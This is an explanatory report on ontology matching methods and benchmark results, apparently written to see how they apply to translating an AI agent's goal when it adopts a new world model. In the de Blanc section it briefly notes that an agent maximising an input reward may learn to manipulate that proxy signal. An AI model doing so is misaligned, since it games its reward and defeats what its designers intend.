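# Ontology matching as a precedent for translating goals between world models

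## What ontology matching does, and the goal-translation problem it resembles

Ontology matching is the branch of computer science concerned with finding which concepts in one formal vocabulary correspond to which concepts in another. Hospitals, libraries, shops and research projects describe their data in their own vocabularies. Before two of them can pool that data, somebody has to find out that "author" in one vocabulary means "creator" in the other, or that a "monograph" in one is a kind of "book" in the other. People can do this by hand for a few dozen terms, but researchers write programs to match larger vocabularies. One of the field's public tests matches a mouse anatomy with 2,744 classes to a thesaurus of human anatomy with 3,304, which makes about nine million possible pairs.

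AI safety researchers face a similar problem. An artificial agent plans using a world model, which is an internal description of its environment, and its designers may write its goal in that model's terms. If the agent later replaces the model with a better one, the goal may refer to things that the new model does not contain. Goal translation means using the old goal to construct one in the new model's terms. Engineers have decades of practice at translating between vocabularies, and this report examines how much of that practice would help with goals.

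### Ontologies, correspondences and alignments

In their survey *Ontology Matching* (2013), Pavel Shvaiko and Jérôme Euzenat describe an ontology as a vocabulary for some domain plus a specification of what its terms mean. The specification can be loose or strict, so an ontology can be anything from a plain list of terms to a theory with a full set of logical axioms. The entities in an ontology are classes (kinds of thing, such as Paper), properties (relations and attributes, such as hasAuthor) and individuals. An individual that falls under a class is an instance of it. AI safety writers use "ontology" in a related sense, to mean the set of things in an agent's world model.

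A schema is the set of tables, columns and constraints that organise a database. Shvaiko and Euzenat (2004), in *A Survey of Schema-based Matching Approaches*, note that designers usually decide what a schema means while building it but don't record that meaning in the database, so a program that reads the schema later has to guess. An ontology includes some of its meaning as axioms, such as "every monograph is a book", which a program can reason with. But real ontologies also contain many obscure labels, and schema matching and ontology matching freely borrow methods from each other. A knowledge graph stores facts as subject, relation and object, such as "this paper, has author, that person".

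The unit of matching is the correspondence, a claim that an entity in one ontology stands in a stated relation to an entity in another. The first entity may be equivalent to the second, broader than it, narrower than it, or disjoint from it (nothing falls under both). In Shvaiko and Euzenat's example, one online shop buys another. Their correspondence ⟨id, Book, Monograph, ⊒⟩ contains an identifier, an entity from each shop's ontology, and a relation. It means that Book in the first ontology is broader than Monograph in the second.

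A correspondence often also has a confidence score, usually a number from 0 to 1. In an example from Shvaiko and Euzenat's 2004 survey, a program compares "Photo and Cameras" in one product catalogue with "Cameras and Photo" in another, scores their equivalence at 0.67, and keeps the pair because its threshold is 0.55. A higher score is supposed to mean that the relation is more likely to hold, but the definition doesn't require correspondences scored 0.67 to be correct two-thirds of the time.

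An alignment is a set of correspondences between two ontologies, and a matcher is a program that takes two ontologies and returns an alignment. An entity in one ontology may have several counterparts in the other, or none. The term "alignment" is an analogy with the alignment of molecular sequences, according to Ontology Matching's *Terminology*, the glossary of Euzenat and Shvaiko's textbook. It has no connection with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

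Matching is also only the first step in a translation. After a matcher determines the alignment, another program has to interpret it for the purpose at hand, for instance by generating queries that convert one shop's records to the other's format.

### Why two descriptions of one domain differ

Two careful teams describing the same domain will still produce different ontologies. Bouquet, Euzenat and colleagues (2004), in *D2.2.1 Specification of a common framework for characterizing alignment*, a report for the European research network Knowledge Web, attribute this to implicit assumptions. An ontology depends on its designers' goals, background knowledge and biases, however hard they try to be objective.

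Most of the visible mismatches between ontologies are in their names. Designers use different words for one thing (Paper and Article), one word for different things, words from different languages, and different spellings and abbreviations. As a result, two ontologies can agree in content but share almost no labels. Bouquet and colleagues regard naming mismatches as shallower than differences in content but no less important, because most real cases involve them.

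Differences in structure are more fundamental. Noy (2004), in *Semantic Integration*, gives the example of time, which one ontology may represent as points and another as intervals. Similarly, one designer may create a class for something that another expresses as a property value. Ontologies also differ in granularity, or level of detail, as when one stops at Decision and another lists six kinds of decision. Coverage is the part of the domain that an ontology describes. For example, one conference ontology may include hotel bookings and another may not.

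Researchers have classified these differences in more than one way. Visser, Jones and colleagues (1997) distinguished mismatches in how people conceive of a domain from mismatches in how they write that conception down. Bouquet and colleagues later separated "metaphysical" differences, in how ontologies break the world into pieces, from "epistemic" ones, in what they assert about the pieces. For example, two ontologies may both contain Author and Reviewer, while only one has an axiom that nobody can be both. For goals, a cruder distinction probably matters most, which is whether a good dictionary would remove the difference. It would if only the names differ, but it can't supply a distinction that one side never drew.

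### An accepted paper and a funder's rule

Suppose that two ontologies describe the papers at an academic conference. Ontology A has a class AcceptedPaper. Ontology B instead has a class Paper and a property hasDecision that links a paper to a decision. A decision can be an Acceptance, which is either final or conditional on the authors making certain changes. A funder has written a rule in A's terms to pay 1 for each AcceptedPaper. The conference then moves its records to B, and the rule has to work there.

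The funder is imaginary, but the mismatch is familiar. Zhou and colleagues (2020) use an AcceptedPaper class from the conference domain to illustrate their point that alignments between real ontologies contain many relations more complex than those matchers then searched for. OAEI's *Complex track* (2026), a current public test, includes three ontologies of conference organisation in its datasets.

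B has no single class equivalent to AcceptedPaper. The nearest is Paper, and the correspondence "AcceptedPaper is narrower than Paper" is true, but it helps the funder little, because a rule that pays 1 for each Paper also pays for rejected ones. A more useful candidate is that AcceptedPaper is equivalent to "Paper with a hasDecision link to an Acceptance". This is a complex correspondence, meaning that at least one side is an expression combining several entities.

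That resolves the difference in structure but not the difference in granularity. Suppose there are three papers, one with a final acceptance, one with a conditional acceptance and one with a rejection. If AcceptedPaper was meant to include conditional acceptances, the funder owes 2; if not, the funder owes 1. A's vocabulary can't settle which was meant, because it has no terms for distinguishing conditional from final acceptance.

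### From database integration to public contests

Engineers first met this kind of problem in databases, when companies wanted joint access to tables that different people had designed. By 1986 there were enough methods for Batini, Lenzerini and Navathe to publish a comparative analysis. The growth of the internet then revived research on integration, as Visser and colleagues noted, and ontologies became central to it. The Semantic Web, a programme to publish data on the web in a form that programs can interpret, called for many ontologies. In their textbook *Ontology Matching* (2013), Euzenat and Shvaiko observe that different parties adopt different ontologies, so ontologies only raise the problem to a higher level. People had hoped they would solve it. In their 2004 survey, Shvaiko and Euzenat looked at three earlier reviews of matching, from artificial intelligence, information systems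 and databases, and found that the three analysed entirely separate sets of systems. Public contests began the same year and let people compare matchers on the same tests.

According to its *2026 Campaign* page, the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) has run evaluation campaigns since 2004 and plans to present the 2026 results at a workshop in late October. The 2025 campaign had 12 tracks and 20 participants (Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025, *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025*).

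The basic scores compare the matcher's alignment M with a reference alignment R, which people have usually made. In the definitions that Euzenat and Shvaiko (2014) give in their *Ontology matching tutorial*, precision is the share of proposed correspondences that are right, and recall is the share of right correspondences that the matcher found:

- precision = |M ∩ R| / |M|
- recall = |M ∩ R| / |R|

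F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose experts have agreed on 10 correspondences between two conference ontologies, and a matcher returns 8, of which 6 are among the experts' 10. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F1 is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A matcher that returns only one correspondence, which is correct, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, but its F1 is only 0.18.

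All three scores give every correspondence the same weight. If one of the four that the matcher missed is the one for AcceptedPaper, that miss lowers the scores no more than any other would, but the funder's rule stops working.

### De Blanc's statement of the problem

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, described what happens when a goal needs translating. He wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early AI safety organisation. It considers agents that use a model to predict the results of their actions and a utility function to rate those results. The utility function assigns a number to each state of the world that the agent's ontology allows. If O₀ is the old ontology, the goal is a function U: O₀ → ℝ.

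A programmer who writes U by hand has to decide what each state in the ontology is worth, so the programmer must understand the ontology. That is a reason to start the agent with a simple, legible model. But an agent that can never change its model is not very powerful. Once the agent comes to regard a new ontology O₁ as more accurate, U still assigns values to the states of O₀, while the agent's predictions are about the states of O₁. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The original goal may not be well defined on O₁, and the agent cannot plan towards it until the crisis is resolved.

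His example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. Then a quantum model replaces the classical one. In the new ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Physicists have a quantum account of temperature, so this particular goal can probably survive the change, but translating it requires a mapping between the two theories that the utility function does not contain.

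One way to avoid the difficulty is to define the goal over the agent's inputs, since the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a universal agent, does this by maximising the reward it receives as part of its input. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its environment, and the reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. A goal about the environment itself still has to be translated between world models.

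### What the two tasks share, and where they part

The funder's rule is a small example of an ontological crisis. The funder's utility is the number of AcceptedPapers in a state of A, but B describes the same conference using a different kind of state. Matching and goal translation both start with two vocabularies for the same world and no given translation between them. Both also rest on the hope, expressed by de Blanc, that two models of the same reality should each resemble it and therefore resemble each other.

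One application of matching, which Euzenat and Shvaiko list as ontology evolution, closely resembles the agent's situation. When an ontology changes, a matcher aligns the old version with the new one, and a second program uses the alignment to transfer the old knowledge base to the new version. Translating a goal between world models would follow much the same outline, with the goal in place of the knowledge base.

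The two problems arise in less similar circumstances. Shvaiko and Euzenat describe traditional uses of matching in which people match ontologies at design time, before the system runs, by hand or with partial automation. Some newer uses, such as web services that must work together at short notice, need matching at run time. An agent that revises its world model while working must also translate its goal at run time, and whoever wrote the goal may not be there to explain what it meant.

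The larger difference is in the required output. A matcher returns a set of correspondences between entities and may leave any entity unmatched, but an agent needs a number for every state its plans might bring about.

An example with three papers shows the gap. In A each paper is accepted or not, which gives 2³ = 8 states. In B each paper has a final acceptance, a conditional acceptance or no acceptance, which gives 3³ = 27. An alignment might classify papers with final acceptances as AcceptedPapers and rule out papers with no acceptance, but leave conditional acceptances unclassified. It could score a precision of 1, yet it would fix the funder's payment only in the 8 states of B that contain no conditional acceptance. In the other 19 it would give only a lower and an upper limit on the payment.

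A database engineer can accept that, flag the conditional acceptances and ask the funder. But an agent that chooses actions by their average utility cannot compute the average when some of the utilities are missing. If it skips the 19 states, or counts each conditional acceptance as zero, it has already given them a value, and the alignment gives no reason to prefer that value to any other within the limits.

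## Matching by names and descriptions

Most matchers start by comparing names, which researchers call lexical matching. Before a program can express AcceptedPaper in ontology B's terms, it has to pick out Paper and Acceptance from everything else B describes, such as rooms, reviewers and registration fees. The three class names have words in common, which is usually enough to shortlist Paper and Acceptance. Lexical matching began with comparing spellings and now also uses language models.

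### From two labels to a score

A simple lexical matcher first normalises the labels. It splits AcceptedPaper at the capital letter, converts everything to lower case and replaces underscores with spaces, so that AcceptedPaper and accepted_paper become the same string. It may also reduce words to their stems, which removes plural endings. However, a common stemming algorithm reduces both "accepted" and "acceptance" to "accept", which removes the distinction between an accepted paper and the decision to accept it.

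The matcher then compares the strings. The strictest test is equality. A looser one is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into the other. The program fills in a table in which d(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other:

d(i, j) = min{ d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

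Here c is 0 if the two current characters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options correspond to deleting a character, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The table starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because emptying a string takes one deletion per character.

The edit distance between "author" and "auditor" is three, because one word becomes the other by replacing "t" with "d" and "h" with "i", then inserting a "t" before "or". Dividing this distance by the length of the longer word and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity of 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. "Author" and "writer" are five edits apart, so their similarity is 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17. A matcher that used only this measure would therefore pair Author with Auditor rather than Writer. Edit distance works well for variant spellings ("organisation" and "organization" score 0.92), but it doesn't measure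 similarity of meaning.

A matcher needs a dictionary to compare names by meaning. WordNet, a database of English, groups synonyms such as "author" and "writer" into sets and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". For medical terms, a matcher can use a specialist thesaurus such as UMLS, which collects terms from many biomedical vocabularies and records which ones name the same concept.

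Finally, the matcher combines its evidence into one score per pair. If it takes the highest score from any source, Author and Writer get 1 from the dictionary, while Author and Auditor stay at 0.57. A threshold of 0.7 keeps only the correct pair. If the matcher averages the two sources, Author and Writer get 0.58 and fall below the same threshold. Developers have to choose a combination method and a threshold for every matcher, and the best settings for one pair of ontologies may work poorly for another.

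These string methods are harder to beat than one might expect. The OAEI's Conference track has 21 matching tasks between ontologies about organising conferences. In the 2025 results from Pour and colleagues, exact equality had an F1 of 0.53 and edit distance had 0.56, while the best of the seven competing matchers reached 0.65.

### Labels as logical formulas

A similarity score does not show which relation holds between two entities. S-Match, a matcher by Fausto Giunchiglia, Pavel Shvaiko and Mikalai Yatskevich, works that out with logic. This approach is known as semantic matching. S-Match takes two trees of labelled nodes, such as product catalogues or folders of files, and goes through four steps:

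1. It looks up the words of each label in WordNet and turns the label into a formula. "Photo and Cameras" becomes photo ∨ camera ("photo or camera"), because a section with that title contains things of either kind.
2. It adds each node's position in the tree. A folder "Papers" inside a folder "Accepted" gets the formula accepted ∧ paper ("accepted and paper").
3. It collects background axioms from WordNet. Synonyms become equivalences, and "is a kind of" becomes an implication.
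4. For each pair of nodes, it tests whether the axioms entail that the two are equivalent, that one is narrower than the other, or that they are disjoint.

Suppose the second tree has a top-level folder "Articles", and WordNet supplies the axiom paper ↔ article. To test whether the accepted papers are narrower than the articles, S-Match looks for a case in which accepted ∧ paper is true and article is false. No such case exists, because the axiom makes every paper an article. The reverse test does find a case, an article that has not been accepted, so the first folder is narrower than the second. For larger formulas, a SAT solver (a program that searches for assignments of true and false that satisfy a formula) runs the same test.

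The method also matches "Photo and Cameras" with "Cameras and Photo" from the earlier example, because their formulas, photo ∨ camera and camera ∨ photo, are equivalent whatever the axioms are.

For a goal, "narrower" is more useful than a number, because the funder would know from it not to pay for every article. But the conclusion depends on the formulas and axioms being correct. "Paper" can also mean a material or a newspaper, and if S-Match chooses the wrong sense, it will use the wrong axioms and derive a false correspondence even though the proof is valid.

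### Language models as matchers

Ontology matching systems now use language models for much of what they once used dictionaries for. The models learn from large amounts of text which expressions people use for the same thing, including many that no thesaurus lists. BERTMap, Agent-OM and LogMap-LLM use language models in quite different ways, and each gives its model different text.

BERTMap uses BERT, a neural network that encodes text as vectors. Macilenti, Stellato and Fiorelli (2024), in *Prompting is not all you need*, describe BERTMap as a classifier made by fine-tuning BERT (training it further) on text from ontologies. Many biomedical ontologies list several labels for one class, such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and pairs of these serve as training examples of synonyms. Pairs of labels from different classes serve as examples of non-synonyms. The trained network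 then estimates how likely a label from one ontology is to be a synonym of a label from the other. BERTMap scores a pair of classes by averaging these estimates over their labels. At this stage the network's input is only the two labels, without definitions or the classes' positions in their hierarchies.

*Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes three retrievers that collect different text about each entity. One takes names and labels, another takes comments and definitions, and a third takes hierarchical and logical relations such as "subclass of". Agent-OM encodes this text as vectors, finds similar entities in the other ontology, and keeps at most three candidates. A language model then helps check these candidates, starting from each ontology in turn to catch invented matches.

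Agent-OM combines the results of the three searches by adding up scores based on rank. If it averaged similarity scores instead, a class with no logical axioms would get nothing from the third search and drop down the list, however well its name and definition matched. Using ranks reduces that penalty, but a rank isn't a probability, so Agent-OM reports only that its confidence in a match is at least 0.90. *Agent-OM* (2023), the paper that introduced the system, favors retrieval over fine-tuning because new information can go into the prompt without retraining the model.

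LogMap-LLM adds a language model to LogMap, an older matcher that uses labels, structure and logical reasoning. LogMap finds the candidate matches and decides most of them by itself. According to *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2026), the language model checks only the candidates with high uncertainty, which a human expert might otherwise check. Each prompt asks about one candidate pair, and some versions add context from the two ontologies. This takes far fewer queries than asking about every pair, but the model can't suggest matches that LogMap missed.

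### The Anatomy track, with and without the easy pairs

The OAEI's Anatomy track, which matches mouse anatomy to human anatomy, shows how much matching can be done by names alone. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2026) page describes many of the correspondences as rather trivial, since simple string comparison finds them, and others as needing careful analysis or medical knowledge. The page also announces preliminary results for this year, but the scores below come from the 2025 report, which is the latest full one.

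| Matcher | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string equality | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.766 | 0.000 |
| LogMap | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.602 |
| LogMap-Bio | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.766 |
| LogMap-LLM | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.899 | 0.588 |
| Agent-OM | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.920 | 0.698 |
| Matcha | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.941 | 0.820 |

Matching names that are identical after normalisation yields 946 correspondences, of which only about three are wrong. This finds 62% of the reference alignment without any dictionary or reasoning. The best matcher, Matcha, has an F1 of 0.941, so decades of further work have raised F1 by about 0.18.

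OAEI (2025) defines recall+ as the share of non-trivial correspondences that a matcher finds, where "non-trivial" means that the two entities have different normalised labels. Matching only identical normalised labels therefore scores zero. Judging by the figures, the reference alignment has roughly 1,500 correspondences, of which some 570 are non-trivial. Matcha finds 82% of the non-trivial ones and misses about a hundred. LSMatch, another entrant, has an F1 of 0.761 but a recall+ of only 0.037, so it finds almost nothing beyond identical labels.

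LogMap-Bio, which draws on additional biomedical ontologies, has higher recall+ than LogMap (0.766 against 0.602) but somewhat lower precision. LogMap-LLM raises precision from 0.917 to 0.964, while recall+ falls slightly, to 0.588. This is as one would expect, since its language model only checks candidates that have already been found and so can remove bad matches but can't add good ones.

Agent-OM came second overall. Its score may be inflated, because the OAEI has used this dataset since 2007 and the language model's training data may have included the answers, though nobody has shown that it did.

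### Biomedical tasks where the rankings change

The Bio-ML track sets five tasks with larger biomedical vocabularies of diseases, drugs, body parts and tumours. Matchers can enter without training examples (unsupervised) or with 30% of the reference correspondences for training (semi-supervised). In the 2025 unsupervised results, LogMap-Bio and LogMap-LLM each came first in two tasks and BERTMap in one:

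| Task | Best matcher | Best F1 | BERTMap | LogMap-LLM | Agent-OM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCIT–DOID (diseases) | LogMap-Bio | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.753 |
| OMIM–ORDO (diseases) | LogMap-Bio | 0.715 | 0.646 | 0.626 | 0.375 |
| SNOMED–FMA (body) | BERTMap | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.682 | – |
| SNOMED–NCIT (drugs) | LogMap-LLM | 0.760 | 0.730 | 0.760 | 0.446 |
| SNOMED–NCIT (tumours) | LogMap-LLM | 0.782 | 0.643 | 0.782 | 0.211 |

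LogMap-Bio uses no language model, yet it gets the top score as often as any system that uses one. Agent-OM, second in Anatomy, is far behind on these large tasks. Much of that may be due to the choice of model, since Qiang and colleagues used the commercial GPT-4o for Anatomy but a small free model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, for the large tasks. Even with the same small model, Agent-OM's scores range from 0.211 to 0.753, so a result on one pair of vocabularies is a poor guide to results on another.

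Training examples change the order again. In the semi-supervised results, BioGITOM (a learned matcher) leads both disease tasks, BERTMap leads the body and drug tasks, and plain LogMap leads the tumour task, although the text of the report credits BioGITOM with three wins. Results with and without training examples are also hard to compare directly because, as OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025) page explains, the semi-supervised test leaves out the 30% of correspondences used for training. LogMap doesn't use the examples, but this omission alone raises its F1 on tumours from 0.736 to 0.774.

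In a second part of the track, each matcher ranks a set of candidates containing one right answer and several difficult wrong ones. On tumours, BERTMap's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer) is 0.954, so it nearly always puts the right answer first. Its F1 on the same task is only 0.643, lower than the 0.752 of BERTMapLt, a light version without the fine-tuned network. Picking the best of a few candidates is evidently easier than deciding whether each entity in a vocabulary has a counterpart at all. An agent translating its goal would need to do the latter, because the new world model might contain no counterpart.

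### A prompting recipe on an unpublished alignment

Public tests have another weakness when the matcher is a language model, since the answers are often on the web. Macilenti and colleagues took a method that had done fairly well on the Conference track and tried it on an unpublished alignment. The original method, by Norouzi and colleagues, puts both ontologies into a prompt as formatted text and asks GPT-4 for the matches. It has seven versions of the prompt.

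The new test used reduced versions of two thesauri, the Italian Senate's TESEO and the European Union's EuroVoc, with 300 concepts each. Experts had aligned them by hand and found 101 correspondences. Macilenti and colleagues first repeated the Conference experiment to check that they were using the method properly, and got results consistent with the published ones. They then ran each prompt five times on the thesauri. F1 fell from 0.45–0.52 on the Conference track to 0.03–0.13 on the thesauri. One prompt's recall fell from 0.92 to 0.13, and the prompts that had worked best on the Conference track no longer ranked first.

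They suggest three main causes:

- **Size.** The thesauri are larger than the conference ontologies, which have about 100 classes and properties on average. The number of possible pairs grows with the product of the two sizes, from roughly 10,000 to 90,000. Models also tend to use the middle of a long prompt less well than its beginning and end.
- **Semantic complexity.** The reference alignment includes broader and narrower concepts as well as equivalent ones. GPT-4 proposed many such correspondences and never got one right.
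- **Data contamination.** GPT-4 may have seen the Conference answers during training. It could not have found the thesaurus alignment on the web.

The second cause can't explain the whole drop. Macilenti and colleagues left out six correspondences that were only "related", and 38 of the remaining 95 were broader or narrower. A system that missed all 38 could still reach a recall of 0.60, but the best prompt averaged 0.15. Scores improved when they counted only equivalences, though not to the Conference level. The experiment can't separate the effects of size and contamination, because the new alignment was both larger and unpublished. Most of the correct matches were between concepts with the same main label, which a string comparison would have found with very little computation.

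GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models would probably do better. But better results would not rule out contamination, since the public answers have had more time to enter newer models' training data. A fair repeat would need another private alignment.

Later work suggests that much of the problem lay in the method. *Ontology Matching with Large Language Models and Prioritized Depth-First Search* (2025) combines a search for candidates with prompts to a language model, and reports the highest F1 in five of seven unsupervised tasks from the 2024 OAEI. Those tasks are public too, so the result supports retrieving candidates first but doesn't rule out contamination. Macilenti, Fiorelli and Stellato (2025) moved away from pure prompting in *SISMA*, which matches concepts by comparing sentence embeddings, vectors that encode the meaning of whole pieces of text.

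In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) work within the limits that Macilenti and colleagues found. They asked nine language models to turn ten provisions of EU law into logical decision trees, then used a language model to match the concepts in the trees. Each provision produced fewer than a thousand nodes, and the matching only had to find equivalences. They also cite Parciak and colleagues (2024), who found that prompts comparing one element with a set of candidates did better than prompts comparing single pairs or everything at once.

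Vernie and Grabmair's main result is that trees whose concepts mostly matched still gave different verdicts in many cases. For example, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that categorises people by race for law enforcement. Some of the disagreements may come from bad matches, because Vernie and Grabmair had no reference alignment and could check only whether their matcher was consistent. But two rules can also use the same concepts and combine them differently, so matching concepts may not be enough to translate a rule.

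Other recent work finds the same strengths and weaknesses in language models. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) reports that they find good candidates for entities with similar names but still have trouble with fine differences in meaning and with using an ontology's structure. Santos Sousa, Lima and Trojahn (2026), in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data*, give the example of FullName in one ontology and FirstName and LastName in another. Embeddings place all three close together but don't supply the rule for joining the first and last names in the right order. Without that rule nobody can convert the data, and the funder has the same problem with AcceptedPaper.

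### Why names work

Matching by names works because the people who wrote both ontologies share a language. An anatomist labeling a class in a mouse ontology uses the word her colleagues use so that they will understand it, and the author of the human ontology does the same. By learning the same vocabulary, the two authors have already done most of the matching before a program compares their labels. WordNet, UMLS and language models extend this method to people who chose different words, but they also depend on records of how people use language.

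The MultiFarm track comes close to an experiment on this point. It uses seven of the conference ontologies, translated into 12 other languages, and matchers have to align, say, a German one with a different one in Arabic. The ontologies keep their content and structure but no longer share a language. In 2025 the best F1 was 0.44, by LSMatch-Multilingual, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.30. The OAEI (2025) results page also gives F1 scores of 0.37 and 0.43 for the same system, depending on the method of averaging over tasks.

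LogMap took part in both tests, with a recall of 0.58 on the English conference ontologies and 0.10 on MultiFarm. The comparison is rough because the scored MultiFarm tasks cover only some of the ontology pairs, but MultiFarm takes its reference alignments from the same Conference set. LogMap's precision stayed high, at 0.87, but it found very few matches even though it uses structure and logical reasoning as well as names. LogMap, at least, apparently needs some matching names before it can use the other evidence.

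Current language models can probably do better than 0.44. Agent-OM also entered MultiFarm, but a platform or communication problem kept its results from being published. On an archaeology test with fewer than 20 correct correspondences, LogMap's F1 fell from 0.73 between two German vocabularies to 0.10 between German and English, while Agent-OM's fell only from 0.48 to 0.37. Qiang and colleagues found that matching worked better when one side was in English or when the two languages came from the same family. This fits the idea that a language model provides some of the shared vocabulary, and provides more for languages in which it was trained on more text.

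An agent's world model may or may not have this advantage. If engineers write both the old and new models in English terms, or the agent describes its concepts in English, a lexical matcher could produce a good shortlist for each term in the goal. If the new model consists of learned vectors without labels, the matcher has no text to compare. An agent might also form a concept that people have never needed and label it with the nearest English word. The word's usual meaning would then be only weak evidence about the agent's concept.

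### When the same word means something else

Shared names can also mislead. Suppose the conference's submission system uses a third ontology, C, whose designers also included a class called AcceptedPaper, but used it for submissions that have passed the format check and gone out to reviewers. Of 200 submissions, 100 pass the check and 25 get into the programme. Every string measure gives the two AcceptedPaper classes a perfect score, and S-Match derives the same formula for both. If the funder's rule is translated into C through this correspondence, the funder pays for 100 submissions instead of 25. A matcher that read the classes' definitions might detect the difference, if those definitions had been written down.

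How often this happens depends on the field. In Anatomy, exact equality has a precision of 0.997. In the Conference track it is 0.76, so about a quarter of the pairs with identical names are not in the reference alignment. The organisers use a corrected reference and may have removed some acceptable matches for logical reasons, so the share of real false friends is probably lower. Macilenti and colleagues also list false friends among the difficulties of their thesauri. Qiang and colleagues, however, find them rare in some biomedical tasks, where they suggest matching by name first and using a language model only if the results are poor.

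An agent that revises its own world model may be especially prone to this error, because it has good reason to keep its old labels. In de Blanc's example, the classical and quantum models could both contain the word "atom". In the classical model, an atom is a small body with a definite position and speed, and the agent's utility depends on how such bodies move. In the quantum model, nothing has both an exact position and an exact speed. A lexical matcher would pair the two "atom" entries with a score of 1, but the utility function would still require a position and a speed that the new entry doesn't have.

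## Matching by structure

A matcher can also compare the relations between entities, which researchers call structural matching. An agent would depend on this method if its new world model had no labels.

### Similarity flooding

Melnik, Garcia-Molina and Rahm (2002), in *Similarity Flooding*, start from the idea that two things are probably similar if their neighbours are similar. Their algorithm works on anything a program can draw as a graph, including database schemas and ontologies. It has five steps:

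1. Turn each schema into a graph of nodes joined by labelled arrows.
2. Compare names to give every pair of nodes, one from each graph, a starting similarity.
3. Build a second graph whose nodes are these pairs. Link the pair (x, y) to the pair (x′, y′) if an arrow with the same label runs from x to x′ in the first schema and from y to y′ in the second.
4. Let each pair add to the similarity of its neighbours, divide all the values by the largest, and repeat until they stop changing.
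5. Keep the best pairs.

The update in step 4 is

σᵢ₊₁(x, y) = [σᵢ(x, y) + Σ w · σᵢ(u, v)] / m

Here σᵢ(x, y) is the similarity of x and y after i rounds, and the sum runs over all pairs (u, v) linked to (x, y) in either direction. The weight w is the share of a neighbour's similarity that passes along the link. If a pair has one outgoing "writes" link, its full similarity passes along that link; if it has two, half passes along each. Dividing by m, the largest value in that round, keeps the top score at 1.

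In the earlier example, edit distance gave Author and Auditor 0.57 but Author and Writer only 0.17. Suppose the first ontology says that an Author writes a Paper, and the second says that a Writer writes a Paper and an Auditor checks an Invoice. The only link in the pair graph is then between Author–Writer and Paper–Paper. Two rounds give these values:

| Pair | Start | Round 1, sum | Round 1, divided by 1.17 | Round 2, sum | Round 2, divided by 2 |
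|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper–Paper | 1.00 | 1.00 + 0.17 = 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Author–Writer | 0.17 | 0.17 + 1.00 = 1.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Author–Auditor | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

After one round, Writer ranks above Auditor as a match for Author. The score for Author–Auditor then halves every round because the pair has no neighbours to raise it.

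Melnik and colleagues give a larger example with two staff databases. The column Dept was equally similar to DeptNo and DeptName when the algorithm compared only names, scoring 0.66 with each. But Dept and DeptName both contain text, while DeptNo contains numbers, so DeptName scored higher once the algorithm passed similarity through the data types. The algorithm also matched the tables Personnel and Employee, even though their names have nothing useful in common.

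Melnik and colleagues evaluated the algorithm by estimating how much work it would save someone who had to correct its output by deleting wrong correspondences and adding missing ones. They calculated the saving as recall × (2 − 1/precision). For the earlier matcher, with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.60, the saving is 40%, since its user makes 2 deletions and 4 additions instead of entering all 10 correspondences by hand. Over nine small problems, similarity flooding would have saved seven volunteers an average of 52% of the work. Melnik and colleagues excluded an eighth volunteer as an outlier. The standard of correctness was loose, since almost no two volunteers agreed on the right answer to a problem.

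A good part of that saving still depended on names. When every pair with any textual similarity started from the same value, the saving fell to 30%. Even then, the starting values distinguished pairs that had some text in common from pairs that had none. The algorithm did poorly on one problem where the schemas had very little structure and used synonyms.

Similarity flooding also needs some shared labels for the arrows. Databases have these because labels such as "column" and "type" come from the database language, whoever designed the schema. But two ontologies may use different words for their relations. If the second ontology in the example had "composes" instead of "writes", the pair graph would have no links and Auditor would get the highest score.

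### Columns with unreadable names and values

Sometimes neither the column names nor the values in a table mean anything to the person matching it. The names may be codes, or the owner may have encrypted the values. *On Schema Matching with Opaque Column Names and Data Values* (Kang and Naughton, 2003) matches such columns by the statistical dependence between them.

They measure dependence by mutual information, which is how much the value in one column reveals about the value in another:

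I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))]

Suppose a table lists four conference papers. Their tracks are theory, theory, systems and systems, their chairs are Kim, Kim, Roy and Roy, and the column for whether the authors have paid reads yes, no, yes and no. Anyone who knows a paper's track also knows its chair, so the mutual information between those columns is 1 bit. Knowing the track doesn't help predict payment, so the mutual information between those columns is 0. Replacing each distinct value with its own code changes neither figure.

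In the second step, Kang and Naughton treat the columns of each table as a graph, with mutual information as the strength of each link, and look for the pairing of columns that makes the two graphs agree best. In the conference table, this would identify the payment column as the one unrelated to the other two, but it would not distinguish the track column from the chair column.

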